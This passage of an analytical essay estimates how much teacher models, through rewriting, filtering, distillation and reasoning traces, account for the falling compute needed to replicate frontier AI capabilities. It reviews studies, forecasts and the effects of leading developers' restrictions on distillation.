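The groups used different tests and scales, so numbers are comparable only within a row. In each case, a larger rewriter helped up to somewhere between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and further increases made little or no difference. The 6.2-billion-parameter student gained 2.5 points when the smallest rewriter was replaced with the 1-billion one, and another 0.2 with the 12-billion one. When Niklaus and colleagues repeated runs with different random starting points, scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the 0.2-point gain could be chance.

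The teacher doesn't have to be bigger than the student. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), models with 3 and 8 billion parameters got better at answering questions about a small set of documents after training on versions rewritten by a teacher of their own size. The benefit eventually stopped growing as the teacher became more capable.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it rewrites text. Maini and colleagues compared four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B scored lowest on general tests, at 59.6%, but its rewritten text produced the best student, though all four students were within a point of one another. Niklaus and colleagues found a larger difference among models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, where Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 did best. Only 68% of the 1,000 SmolLM2 outputs they checked contained a complete solution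 to the problem the model had set, compared with 100% for a Qwen model of the same size. But 115 of Qwen's outputs opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening occurred three times. They think the student learned more from SmolLM2 because its text was more varied.

Maini's company, DatologyAI, sells data preparation, so it benefits if people believe the recipe matters more than the model. But Kang's group at Meta and Niklaus's group at Hugging Face found much the same plateau.

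The main dissent is *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025). They had Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, work out the purpose of a mediocre web page, reason about how to achieve it, and write an improved version. Adding the best results to good web text raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.5 points and its MMLU score from 32.6% to 44.7%. Niklaus and colleagues, who report that Nguyen's group considered a large rewriter necessary, tried the same instructions with smaller ones. The student scored 13.3 with a 270-million-parameter rewriter, 13.7 with 1 billion and 14.6 with 4 billion. A demanding task does seem to need a more capable model. However, the student scored higher still, at 15.3, when the 1-billion-parameter model instead turned each page into a mathematics problem with a worked solution.

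The choice of rewriter greatly affects the cost. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that Nguyen's group used about 352,000 chip-hours to produce 400 billion tokens, while Niklaus's group used about 14,700 to produce 486 billion with SmolLM2. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $700,000 and $29,000 respectively. A developer with a limited budget would do better to spend the difference on training.

### What these experiments leave out

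None of the three groups used a rewriter as strong as the latest Claude or GPT. Results stayed flat for rewriters up to 70 billion parameters, so a sudden improvement beyond that is unlikely, but the students were also far from the frontier. The largest student in the size comparisons had 6.2 billion parameters and was trained on 21 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues also warn that text laid out as problems, tables or questions may help a student partly because it resembles the tests.

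The experiments also varied the teacher only for rewriting, where its strength should matter least. Its strength may matter more when it has to contribute its own knowledge or reasoning. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) used models of several sizes to write training examples for narrow tasks. Larger models wrote better examples for extracting relations from chemistry texts, but the results fluctuated with size for summarising scientific papers.

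Reasoning traces are probably the most important case, since rivals allegedly try so hard to get them. The choice of teacher mattered a great deal in the s1 experiment, so a weak rewriter evidently can't replace a strong reasoner. But the best teacher there was DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. A student learning to reason may well need a strong teacher, but not necessarily a closed one.

### Filtering, and the nanochat example

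A teacher can also improve training text without writing any of it. Most web pages are little use for training, and developers have long filtered them out with simple rules, such as deleting pages with too many short or repeated lines. They now also have a language model grade a sample of pages and train a small classifier to imitate its grades.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this worked for FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open dataset. Hugging Face had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger of the Llama 3 models Meta had released by then, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They instructed it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. The researchers then trained a classifier on 410,000 of the scores. Running it over 15 trillion tokens of web text took 6,000 chip-hours, or about $12,000 at the usual price.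 They kept 1.3 trillion of those tokens.

For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, the educational filter raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a test of school science, from 46% to 57%. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion for a similar score.

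Karpathy's nanochat, which matched GPT-2 for $73 instead of about $43,000, shows how much such a filter could reduce the cost of a complete replication. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly breaks down this 600-fold fall into factors. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each logarithm can be expressed as a share of the total.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
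|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Software tuned to the hardware and set-up | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training text | 8 | 33% |
| All four | 600 | 100% |

GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to. nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, so a model five years newer than GPT-2 had indeed helped to choose its text. The project's chat training also draws on 460,000 examples from SmolTalk, a collection of conversations, according to Willison. But that comes after pre-training, and the comparison with GPT-2 tests the model before it learns to chat. The only teacher that matters here is therefore the one behind the training text, and the most it can account for is

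$$\frac{\ln 8}{\ln 600} \approx 0.33$$

or a third of the fall. Without any of the gain from better text, the run would cost 8 × $73, or about $580. That is still some 74 times cheaper than the original.

The real share is probably smaller. Hugging Face also improved the text with better extraction, removal of duplicates and rules that involve no language model. GPT-2's text had also been filtered for quality, since it came from pages that Reddit users thought worth sharing. The educational filter helps most on tests such as MMLU and ARC, but the average that nanochat has to match also includes commonsense tests. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that models trained on a rival dataset, DCLM, do better on those. If Llama's grades accounted for half of the data gain on a log scale, or a factor of 2.8, they would explain 16% of the fall in price, and losing them would raise the price from $73 to about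 $207.

Byrnes says that his breakdown "might be something like" these numbers and that he didn't check them in detail. If the factor for better text were 16 and the others correspondingly smaller, the ceiling would rise to 43%. The later switch to ClimbMix cut measured training time by 27%, and the *nanochat* project page now lists the cost as about $48. If one also credits a teacher with that entire gain, the ceiling becomes 35%.

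People could also have done the grading. At one minute a page, 460,000 pages would take about 7,700 hours, or $153,000 at $20 an hour. A hobbyist would never pay that for a $73 model, but a company or foundation could pay it once and give away the result, as Hugging Face gave away its dataset. Using Llama saved Hugging Face money on an early step, and everyone who uses the dataset benefits from that saving. But Llama is an open-weight model, and the task only required it to recognise a good explanation for schoolchildren.

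### Open-weight teachers

As the GPT-2 example illustrates, a teacher used to replicate an older capability level has to be good by the standard of that level, which may be far below the current frontier. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a developer that wants to match the frontier of a year ago can download a teacher about eight months ahead of its target. No open-weight model is ahead of this month's frontier, so access to closed models could matter most to a developer trying to match it.

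American developers already use open-weight models as teachers. The Allen Institute for AI used Alibaba's Qwen3 models in the later training of Olmo 3. One method pairs a good answer from the 32-billion-parameter version with a bad one from the 600-million-parameter version and trains the student to prefer the good one. The student learns from the difference between the two answers, so the better teacher doesn't have to be the best model in the world.

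Thinking Machines Lab is a more prominent example. It pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began the fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, a venture capital firm, doesn't say how much data this was or what the data contributed to Inkling. It also reports that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese models.

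### What an open-weight teacher inherits

Kimi K2.5 is a doubtful example of independence from the frontier, because Anthropic accuses its developer, Moonshot, of training on Claude's outputs. Sequoia describes a chain in which Chinese developers allegedly extract capabilities from closed American models to build open-weight models, which American developers then lawfully use to improve their own. If that is right, Thinking Machines got some of Claude's influence indirectly. The chain is plausible, although Sequoia is also promoting its own proposal that American developers sell training rights to approved Western companies.

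It is unclear how much Claude indirectly influences models trained on Kimi's outputs. Even the highest estimate of what Moonshot had obtained from Claude by February 2026, 85 billion tokens, is only 0.6% of the roughly 15 trillion additional tokens on which it trained Kimi K2.5. That share understates how much Claude's text could matter, because a developer would use it mostly in fine-tuning, where a small amount has a large effect. Thinking Machines also used Kimi's outputs to begin fine-tuning, the stage at which any influence from Claude would be strongest. Measuring this influence would require training a version of Kimi without Claude's outputs, using both versions as teachers and comparing the students, and nobody has published such a test.

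Other open-weight teachers probably got less of their ability from the closed models. For example, if DeepSeek's disputed account of R1 is accurate, a model trained on R1's outputs mostly learns what DeepSeek itself paid to discover.

The small rewriters also had help from larger models. Google distilled all its Gemma 3 models from a larger one, including the 1-billion-parameter version that did so well for Niklaus and colleagues. The pages they gave it to rewrite had passed the filter based on Llama's grades. Their results show that a developer can rewrite the web with a very small model, but not that such a model would be as good if no large one had existed. Showing that would require a small rewriter whose makers had never used a stronger model.

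This ancestry matters more for who deserves credit than for a developer's costs. Anyone who downloads Gemma or Kimi can keep using it whatever Google, Moonshot or Anthropic later decides, but the developer does depend on somebody continuing to release better models. Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, though they have announced no policy.

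### Model-written text on the web

A model can learn from another model's output without its developer choosing a teacher. DeepSeek, for example, collected web pages that contained answers by OpenAI's models. Any developer that collects recent web pages will pick up such text, while GPT-2's developers had hardly any to collect in 2019. Any benefit nanochat got from this text is already included in the factor of 8 for better text, so it doesn't raise the ceiling of one third.

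Filtering may increase the share of chatbot-written text in training data. The DCLM classifier was trained to recognize good text using popular explanations from a Reddit forum and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly written by GPT-4. It gives high scores to pages that resemble these examples, and chatbot-written pages are likely to resemble them. If 2% of web text came from chatbots, and a filter kept 8% of human text but 24% of chatbot text, the chatbot share of the filtered text would be nearly 6%.

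It is unclear whether this makes training cheaper. Researchers have worried about model collapse, in which models that learn from other models' text gradually lose the variety of human writing. Kang and colleagues saw no collapse after one round of training on rewritten pages, but their results with textbooks partly matched this prediction. Niklaus and colleagues got better student models from every type of rewritten text when they mixed it with original web pages. Accidental text is also less useful than text a developer has requested, because nobody has chosen its subjects or checked its answers. A few stray chatbot replies could teach a model to call itself Claude without teaching it much of what Claude can do.

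## How much of the measured fall in training compute runs through teachers

A developer that trains on recent web pages can be using a teacher's output without knowing it, so counting the companies that admit to using teachers won't show how much teachers matter. Another approach is to compare how fast the training compute needed to match an older model has fallen with how fast it would have fallen without teachers. The difference would be the teachers' contribution. Published estimates of the first rate have central values ranging from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, but researchers have much less evidence about the second.

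These estimates all concern catch-up progress in training compute. If the first model to reach a level of capability needed 10²⁵ operations and another reached it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress was tenfold in a year. This measure excludes savings from cheaper chips, and it isn't comparable with the threefold figure in *The Price of Progress*, which concerns the cost of running a model.

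### Drawing lines and fitting equations

Epoch AI calls the simpler way of measuring catch-up progress "lines on a graph". The researcher chooses a capability level, lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and fits a line whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute. This requires few assumptions, but each line usually has only a handful of points, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that were a trend, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

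The alternative is to fit an equation relating capability, compute and time across many models. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the result depends on the equation. Epoch AI's review of the field describes a problem in an earlier paper by the same author. The paper assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date, and dropping that assumption could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

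Both approaches need a measure of capability that lasts longer than a single benchmark. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built one by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on the same scale. They assume that model $m$ gets the following score on benchmark $b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several benchmarks, the fit can link an easy benchmark from 2019 to a hard one from 2025 even if no model has a useful score on both. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

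### Estimates with and without distilled models

Ho and colleagues then relate capability to training compute, $F_m$:

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b$$

Here $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute, and $b$ (no longer a benchmark) stands for the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate $k$, the researchers needed models that differed in size but not in method. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. Among models at the frontier of capability, leaving out those known to be distilled, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

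$$\exp\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

Because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated fall. Llama 2 alone gives a $k$ of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold fall. With the statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no progress to a 50-fold yearly fall.

The researchers excluded distilled models because they wanted to relate capability to the compute of the final training run, and a teacher adds compute from outside that run. When they included these models, the estimate was about fivefold a year, slightly slower than without them. Taken at face value, this suggests that teachers contribute nothing to the measured fall.

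But the difference is far too small to support that conclusion. The researchers report a new yearly rise in $b$ of 0.3, with an interval from 0.0 to 0.5, and an average $k$ of 0.1625. Those rounded figures give 6.3-fold, not fivefold, so rounding alone can shift the result by more than the distilled models did. The second calculation also includes a fourth family, Qwen2.5, so $k$ differs between the two calculations as well as the sample.

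Adding small distilled models should have little effect on a trend through the most capable models, because they are rarely the most capable of their day. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest $b$ at each date, a trend that an efficient student should affect more. Even there, adding distilled models raised the estimate only from 8-fold to 9-fold with the first Llama family's $k$, and left it at 4-fold and 30-fold with the other two.

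This comparison is weak evidence against a large role for teachers, because the models without a known teacher probably include many that had one. Developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a 2025 frontier model, from GPT-4.5. They also think many recent models learned from synthetic data, in amounts that outsiders don't know.

The choice of method makes a much larger difference than the distilled models do, as the researchers' other estimates show.

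| Method used by Ho and colleagues | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ from three families, without known distilled models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| $k$ from four families, with distilled models | 5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| $k$ from all models with compute estimates | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Single regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Lines on a graph, median of ten capability levels | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

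### Scher's faster estimate and Shah's objections

Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, thinks the last method deserves more trust than Ho and colleagues give it, because it uses more models than their main estimate. In December 2025 he applied it to Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He drew one line for models scoring at least 5, another for those scoring at least 10, and so on. On the median line, compute fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his judgement of the data at each level gave a 57-fold annual fall.

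The weighted average depends heavily on the line for a score of 45, where the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached that score first, using a huge amount of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Leaving out that line reduces the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. After considering other research, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

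Scher deliberately kept distilled models in the data. Future developers will normally have access to existing models and will use them to write training text, to distil and to help with research, so he sees no principled reason to exclude that help when estimating how much compute they will need to catch up. This makes sense for a forecast as long as access stays open, and he notes that restrictions could prevent some of these uses. But it means his estimate can't show how much that help contributed.

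Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 drove the result. In his view, their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so they were easier to catch up with than GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models and got a weighted average of 44-fold and the same median. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of two data points.

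Shah's other objections are stronger. The individual lines differ so much that he doubts the method is reliable. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, one line implied that compute fell by a factor of more than 10¹⁶ a year. Developers may also tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training text over time. Reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Shah still agreed that catch-up progress is faster than the threefold a year that an older study found for pre-training.

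In Scher's own example, a reasoning model took less compute to train but cost more to run. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with about 7.8 × 10²³, about one-eleventh as many. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the older one generated 8.5 million. Scher estimates that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model, about 11 times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

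Qwen3-30B-A3B is also one of the six small models that Alibaba distilled from its flagships. But Scher found that the two models' base versions, before any fine-tuning, were already very close in capability. Distillation after pre-training can't explain that match, so it can't account for the whole 11-fold saving. If a teacher contributed to the match, it did so through the pre-training text.

### What became of the forecasts

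Scher and Shah also made forecasts that could have tested their views. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in September 2025. Each predicted the least training compute that any model would have needed to reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026.

| Forecaster | Central forecast, in operations | 80% interval | Implied fall in one year |
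|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

A developer training a network that uses 3 billion parameters per token could meet Scher's central forecast with about 11 trillion training tokens, and Shah's with about 17 trillion.

Nobody can score these forecasts as written, because the index changed. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced three of its tests, including MMLU-Pro, with harder ones. The best models then scored at most 50, down from 73, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three more tests, removed one and changed the weights. In early September, it dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered the test. By version 4.3, shortly afterwards, the top score was 53, according to a copy of the company's announcement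 in the newsletter The Code.

So no model had scored 65 on the index in use that month, however much compute its developer had spent. Both forecasters meant a score on the old scale, so this shouldn't count against either of them. Shah had said he was assuming the index would behave predictably for a year, and it didn't. Someone could still settle the question by running the ten old tests on the small models of 2026, if the models' developers disclosed how much compute they had used. Artificial Analysis has also introduced a Progress Index for comparisons over time, which its *AI Trends* page describes as an estimate of general capability across its tests. The Progress Index uses the same kind of statistics as Ho and colleagues' scale.

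Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about which forecaster was right, because each one's central value lies well inside the other's interval. Unless the winning model's developer had also disclosed whether it used a teacher, there would have been no evidence about teachers.

### Three places where a teacher's help could appear

Mertens and colleagues divide efficiency gains into shared, company-specific and model-specific parts. The company-specific part seems most likely to show the effect of teachers.

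Each company's advantage is the factor by which small developers would have to increase their compute to get the same scores. The factor is about 61 for both Nvidia and Microsoft, the highest in the study, and only 2.3 for DeepSeek. Microsoft trained its phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models, and Nvidia distilled its Minitron models from a larger one of its own. Their high factors are consistent with a large benefit from teachers. But the textbooks and exercises in phi's training data resemble the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, so Microsoft's factor may overstate how efficient its training was in general.

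For the 50-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, the company-specific part contributed 0.8 to the log-odds of a correct answer and shared progress contributed 0.7. If teachers were responsible for all of the company-specific part and none of the shared progress, they would account for 53% of the two together. Their share could be higher, because shared progress can also include help from teachers.

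Some of the teachers' effect could also be in the model-specific part, which covers whatever size, date and company don't explain. This part is large: among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. For most fine-tuned models, the researchers had to count only the text used to train the original base model as training data. Any improvement from fine-tuning such a model on a teacher's answers would therefore seem to have required no extra compute. Teachers could raise any of the three parts, so their share can't be calculated from the split.

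### Epoch AI's direct attempt

Epoch AI's best guess for catch-up progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could have done this, because the two designs aren't that different. This is one reason it gives so much weight to better data, especially synthetic data and distillation. But it isn't sure that better data explains the estimates, since some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models.

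In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to estimate directly how much compute a teacher saves. It tentatively concluded that a teacher reduces compute several-fold, based on three cases discussed above.

DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compared these students' pre-training compute with what other models needed to reach the same scores. The students needed several times less compute on GPQA Diamond, a science test, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the same teacher and students give such different results on two tests. A saving measured only in mathematics probably reflects the match between the training examples and the test more than general capability.

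Olmo 3, with its sixfold saving in tokens, covers a wider range of tests. Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens for models of equal size, so the saving in compute was also about sixfold. Distillation accounts for only part of that saving.

The evidence from OpenAI's mini models is the hardest to convert into compute, because it concerns only their size. A model with a quarter of the parameters takes as much compute to train if its developer trains it on four times as many tokens, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how many tokens it used.

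In none of the three cases did the developer also train a matching model in the same way but without a teacher. Epoch AI's several-fold estimate is a reasonable rough guess at the compute saving, but the saving for a particular developer could easily be twice or half as large.

### The compute that student totals leave out

Estimates of catch-up progress usually count the operations in the student's final training run. They leave out the teacher's own training and the work of generating, checking and discarding its outputs. A fuller total would be

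$$F_{\text{total}} = F_{\text{student}} + F_{\text{data}} + w\,F_{\text{teacher}}$$

where $F_{\text{data}}$ is the compute spent on preparing the teacher's outputs and $w$ is the part of the teacher's training that one charges to this student. If the teacher would have existed anyway, $w$ is 0. If its developer built it only to train this student, $w$ is 1.

Alibaba's two Qwen models show how much this choice can matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, and the smaller of the two flagships that served as teachers uses 32 billion. If this flagship was the only teacher and was trained on as much text as the student, its training would have taken 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about ten times as many as the student's. The next table ignores $F_{\text{data}}$ and compares each total with the 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations for Qwen2.5-72B.

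| Part of the teacher's training charged to the student | Total operations | Saving over Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 × 10²⁴ | 11-fold |
| One sixth, because six small models share the teachers | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1-fold |
| All | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | None |

The same problem affects Mertens and colleagues' 50-fold fall, which runs from Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10²¹. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the Minitron figure corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, so it seems to cover only the training done after Nvidia cut Minitron down from a larger model. If all of the larger model's training were counted too, the fall would disappear once that training exceeded 1.2 × 10²³ operations. A 15-billion-parameter model passes that point after about 1.4 trillion tokens.

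Leaving out the teacher's compute makes sense when predicting how much compute a rival will use while it has access to a teacher. But it makes the teacher's contribution look like an improvement in the student's algorithms, so using the estimate to argue that followers hardly need the leaders is circular.

### From a saving to a share

Suppose that catch-up progress has been tenfold a year for two years, so that matching a certain model now takes a hundredth of the original compute. Suppose also that the first developer had no teacher and that a teacher now saves a follower a factor of four, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold". Since the factors multiply, the teacher's share of the fall is

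$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln 100} \approx 0.30$$

The share depends on the period as well as the teacher, so a claim that teachers explain a certain percentage of catch-up progress means little without a starting date. Over one year, the total fall would be only tenfold, and the same fourfold saving would account for 60% of it. Over four years, that saving would account for 15%.

This calculation also assumes that the teacher reduces compute by the same factor whatever other methods the developer uses. But the gains may reinforce each other. A better base model can learn more from a reasoning trace, which may partly explain why s1 succeeded where imitations of ChatGPT had failed. The gains may also overlap. A teacher that rewrites poor web pages adds less if the developer already filters them out. In the following table, the original developer used 100 units of compute and the follower uses 1, but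 the amounts for the combinations in between differ.

| | Independent gains | Gains that reinforce each other | Gains that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods, no teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Old methods, with teacher | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| New methods, no teacher | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| New methods, with teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's share if added before the new methods | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Teacher's share if added after the new methods | 30% | 45% | 15% |

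All three columns show the same 100-fold fall, and in each the teacher's share averages 30% over the two possible orders. But without a teacher, a follower today would need eight times as much training compute in the column where the gains reinforce each other, and only twice as much in the column where they overlap. Published trends contain only the first and last of the four combinations, so we couldn't tell from them which column is closest to reality even if we knew the total fall exactly.

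### Scores that exaggerate the catch-up

If models trained with little compute do better on benchmarks than in real use, the true fall in training compute is smaller than the measured one. Epoch AI thinks distilled models may be especially prone to this, so inflated scores could exaggerate both the total fall and the teachers' contribution to it.

Ho and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing models' capabilities on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with those on benchmarks that none of these developers had reported. The difference was 0.12 units, which could easily be chance, but with $k$ at 0.168 it is equivalent to a twofold change in compute. If recent models trained with less compute had that advantage and the older, higher-compute ones did not, a measured tenfold fall would really be fivefold.

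Newer evidence comes from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis released on 28 October 2026. Private tests or hidden answers now make up 60% of the weight, so developers can't train on those questions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12 with the change of version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters were not yet available for download, scored 46. Among models that people could already download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest, with 32 each. GLM-5.3 had scored 44 on version 4.3 in early September.

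The lost points are not a reliable measure of how much developers had tuned their models to public tests, because a model that wasn't tuned to them can also lose points if the new tasks are harder for it. The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now divides the weight equally among knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Raschka gives the same warning about comparing scores from different versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model on one of the new coding tests, which suggests that its abilities are mostly real.

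### An experiment that could measure the share

To measure the teachers' share, a developer would have to train matched models with and without them. The models would have the same network design, number of trials and final tests, and would differ only in their training text and the source of the grades. One group would learn from human-written text filtered by simple rules. A second would also get text and answers from an older open-weight model, and a third would get them from a current frontier model instead. Comparing the second group with the third would show whether the teacher has to be at the frontier.

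The developer would train each group at several sizes, since a single size would show only how much a teacher raises the score. With several sizes, one can read off how much compute each group needs for the same score. For example, if a frontier teacher added 0.2 units of capability on Ho and colleagues' scale, with their value of $k$, the saving would be

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.2}{0.168}\right) \approx 3.3$$

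The developer would have to repeat everything with an older set of training methods to learn whether the gains reinforce each other or overlap. It should use private tests to limit the effect of tuning, and report the compute for the teacher and its outputs separately so that readers can choose their own value of $w$.

Such an experiment wouldn't need a frontier budget. Testing three kinds of training text with two sets of methods at sizes of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations, and running each combination twice, would take 36 training runs and about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that would cost about $2.9 million, not counting staff, teacher outputs or failed runs. The studies of rewritten web pages used a similar design on a smaller scale, but they tested only one use of a teacher, and their student models were far weaker than the models that rivals sell.

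The group without teachers would be the hardest to set up. Its text would have to come from before chatbot answers became common on the web, or from sources that people had checked. It would also need a fair substitute for the teacher in later training, such as solutions written by people or more reinforcement learning. Without one, the experiment would make teachers look more necessary than they are, because no serious developer that lost its teacher would skip that training.

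## What happened when leaders restricted access

No published experiment directly tests whether cheap replication depends on frontier models' outputs. The nearest substitute is the record of what followers did each time a leading developer restricted access to some of its outputs. If cheap replication depends on those outputs, followers should fall further behind, spend more or look for another teacher. The restrictions are rough tests, because the leaders never cut off all their outputs at once and other things were changing too.

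### Hidden reasoning traces

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces when it released the model in September 2024. Customers saw at most a summary, so a rival could train on o1's answers but not on the full reasoning behind them. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, which is consistent with both companies' accounts of how it was made. If DeepSeek is right that it taught R1-Zero to reason without anyone's traces, hiding o1's traces did little to hold DeepSeek back. If OpenAI is right that DeepSeek extracted the hidden traces, the restriction failed, and we can't tell how DeepSeek would have done without them.

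Google used to show customers Gemini's reasoning traces, which let the s1 team train on them, but replaced them with summaries in May 2025. By then anyone could generate traces with R1 for free, and the s1 team had already got better results from R1's traces than from Gemini's. Google's change therefore mattered less than it would have before R1 came out.

Rivals allegedly went to a lot of trouble in 2026 to extract hidden reasoning from Claude and OpenAI's models, so they must have expected it to be better than the free traces from open-weight models. Their effort doesn't show how well they would have done with the free traces alone.

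### Regional bans and shared information

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic refuses commercial access to Claude in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese models still came within about 3 points of American ones on Epoch AI's index by January 2025. But the US agencies date the distillation campaigns to 2024, so the bans seem to have made access riskier and less convenient without ending it. The small gap is therefore not strong evidence against dependence on frontier models as teachers.

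In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a safety non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Anthropic still counted many more exchanges that summer than in February, so the cooperation didn't quickly cut off the supply. But the count may have risen partly because sharing information helped Anthropic recognise more campaigns.

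The Fudan article predicts that restrictions will at first make the late stages of training more expensive and good synthetic data scarce, and will later push Chinese developers to do more of their own research. The article opposes the restrictions and gives no figures. But if it is right about the sequence, the damage in the first few months after a restriction would overstate how much followers need teacher models in the long run.

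### Anthropic's controls of August to October 2026

Anthropic's latest measures are the most promising test so far, because the company has quantified their effect. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

Anthropic found that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens after the change, a cut of 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This figure covers Claude's hidden reasoning but not its ordinary answers, which a rival can also train on.

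The measured cut can also cover only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. Suppose Anthropic used to detect half of all extraction and counted 100 units, so the true amount was 200. After the change it counts 5 units, but it now detects only a tenth of the extraction because the surviving campaigns are the best hidden. The true amount is then 50, so extraction has fallen by 75% rather than the measured 95%. Nobody outside the company can check which figure is closer to the truth.

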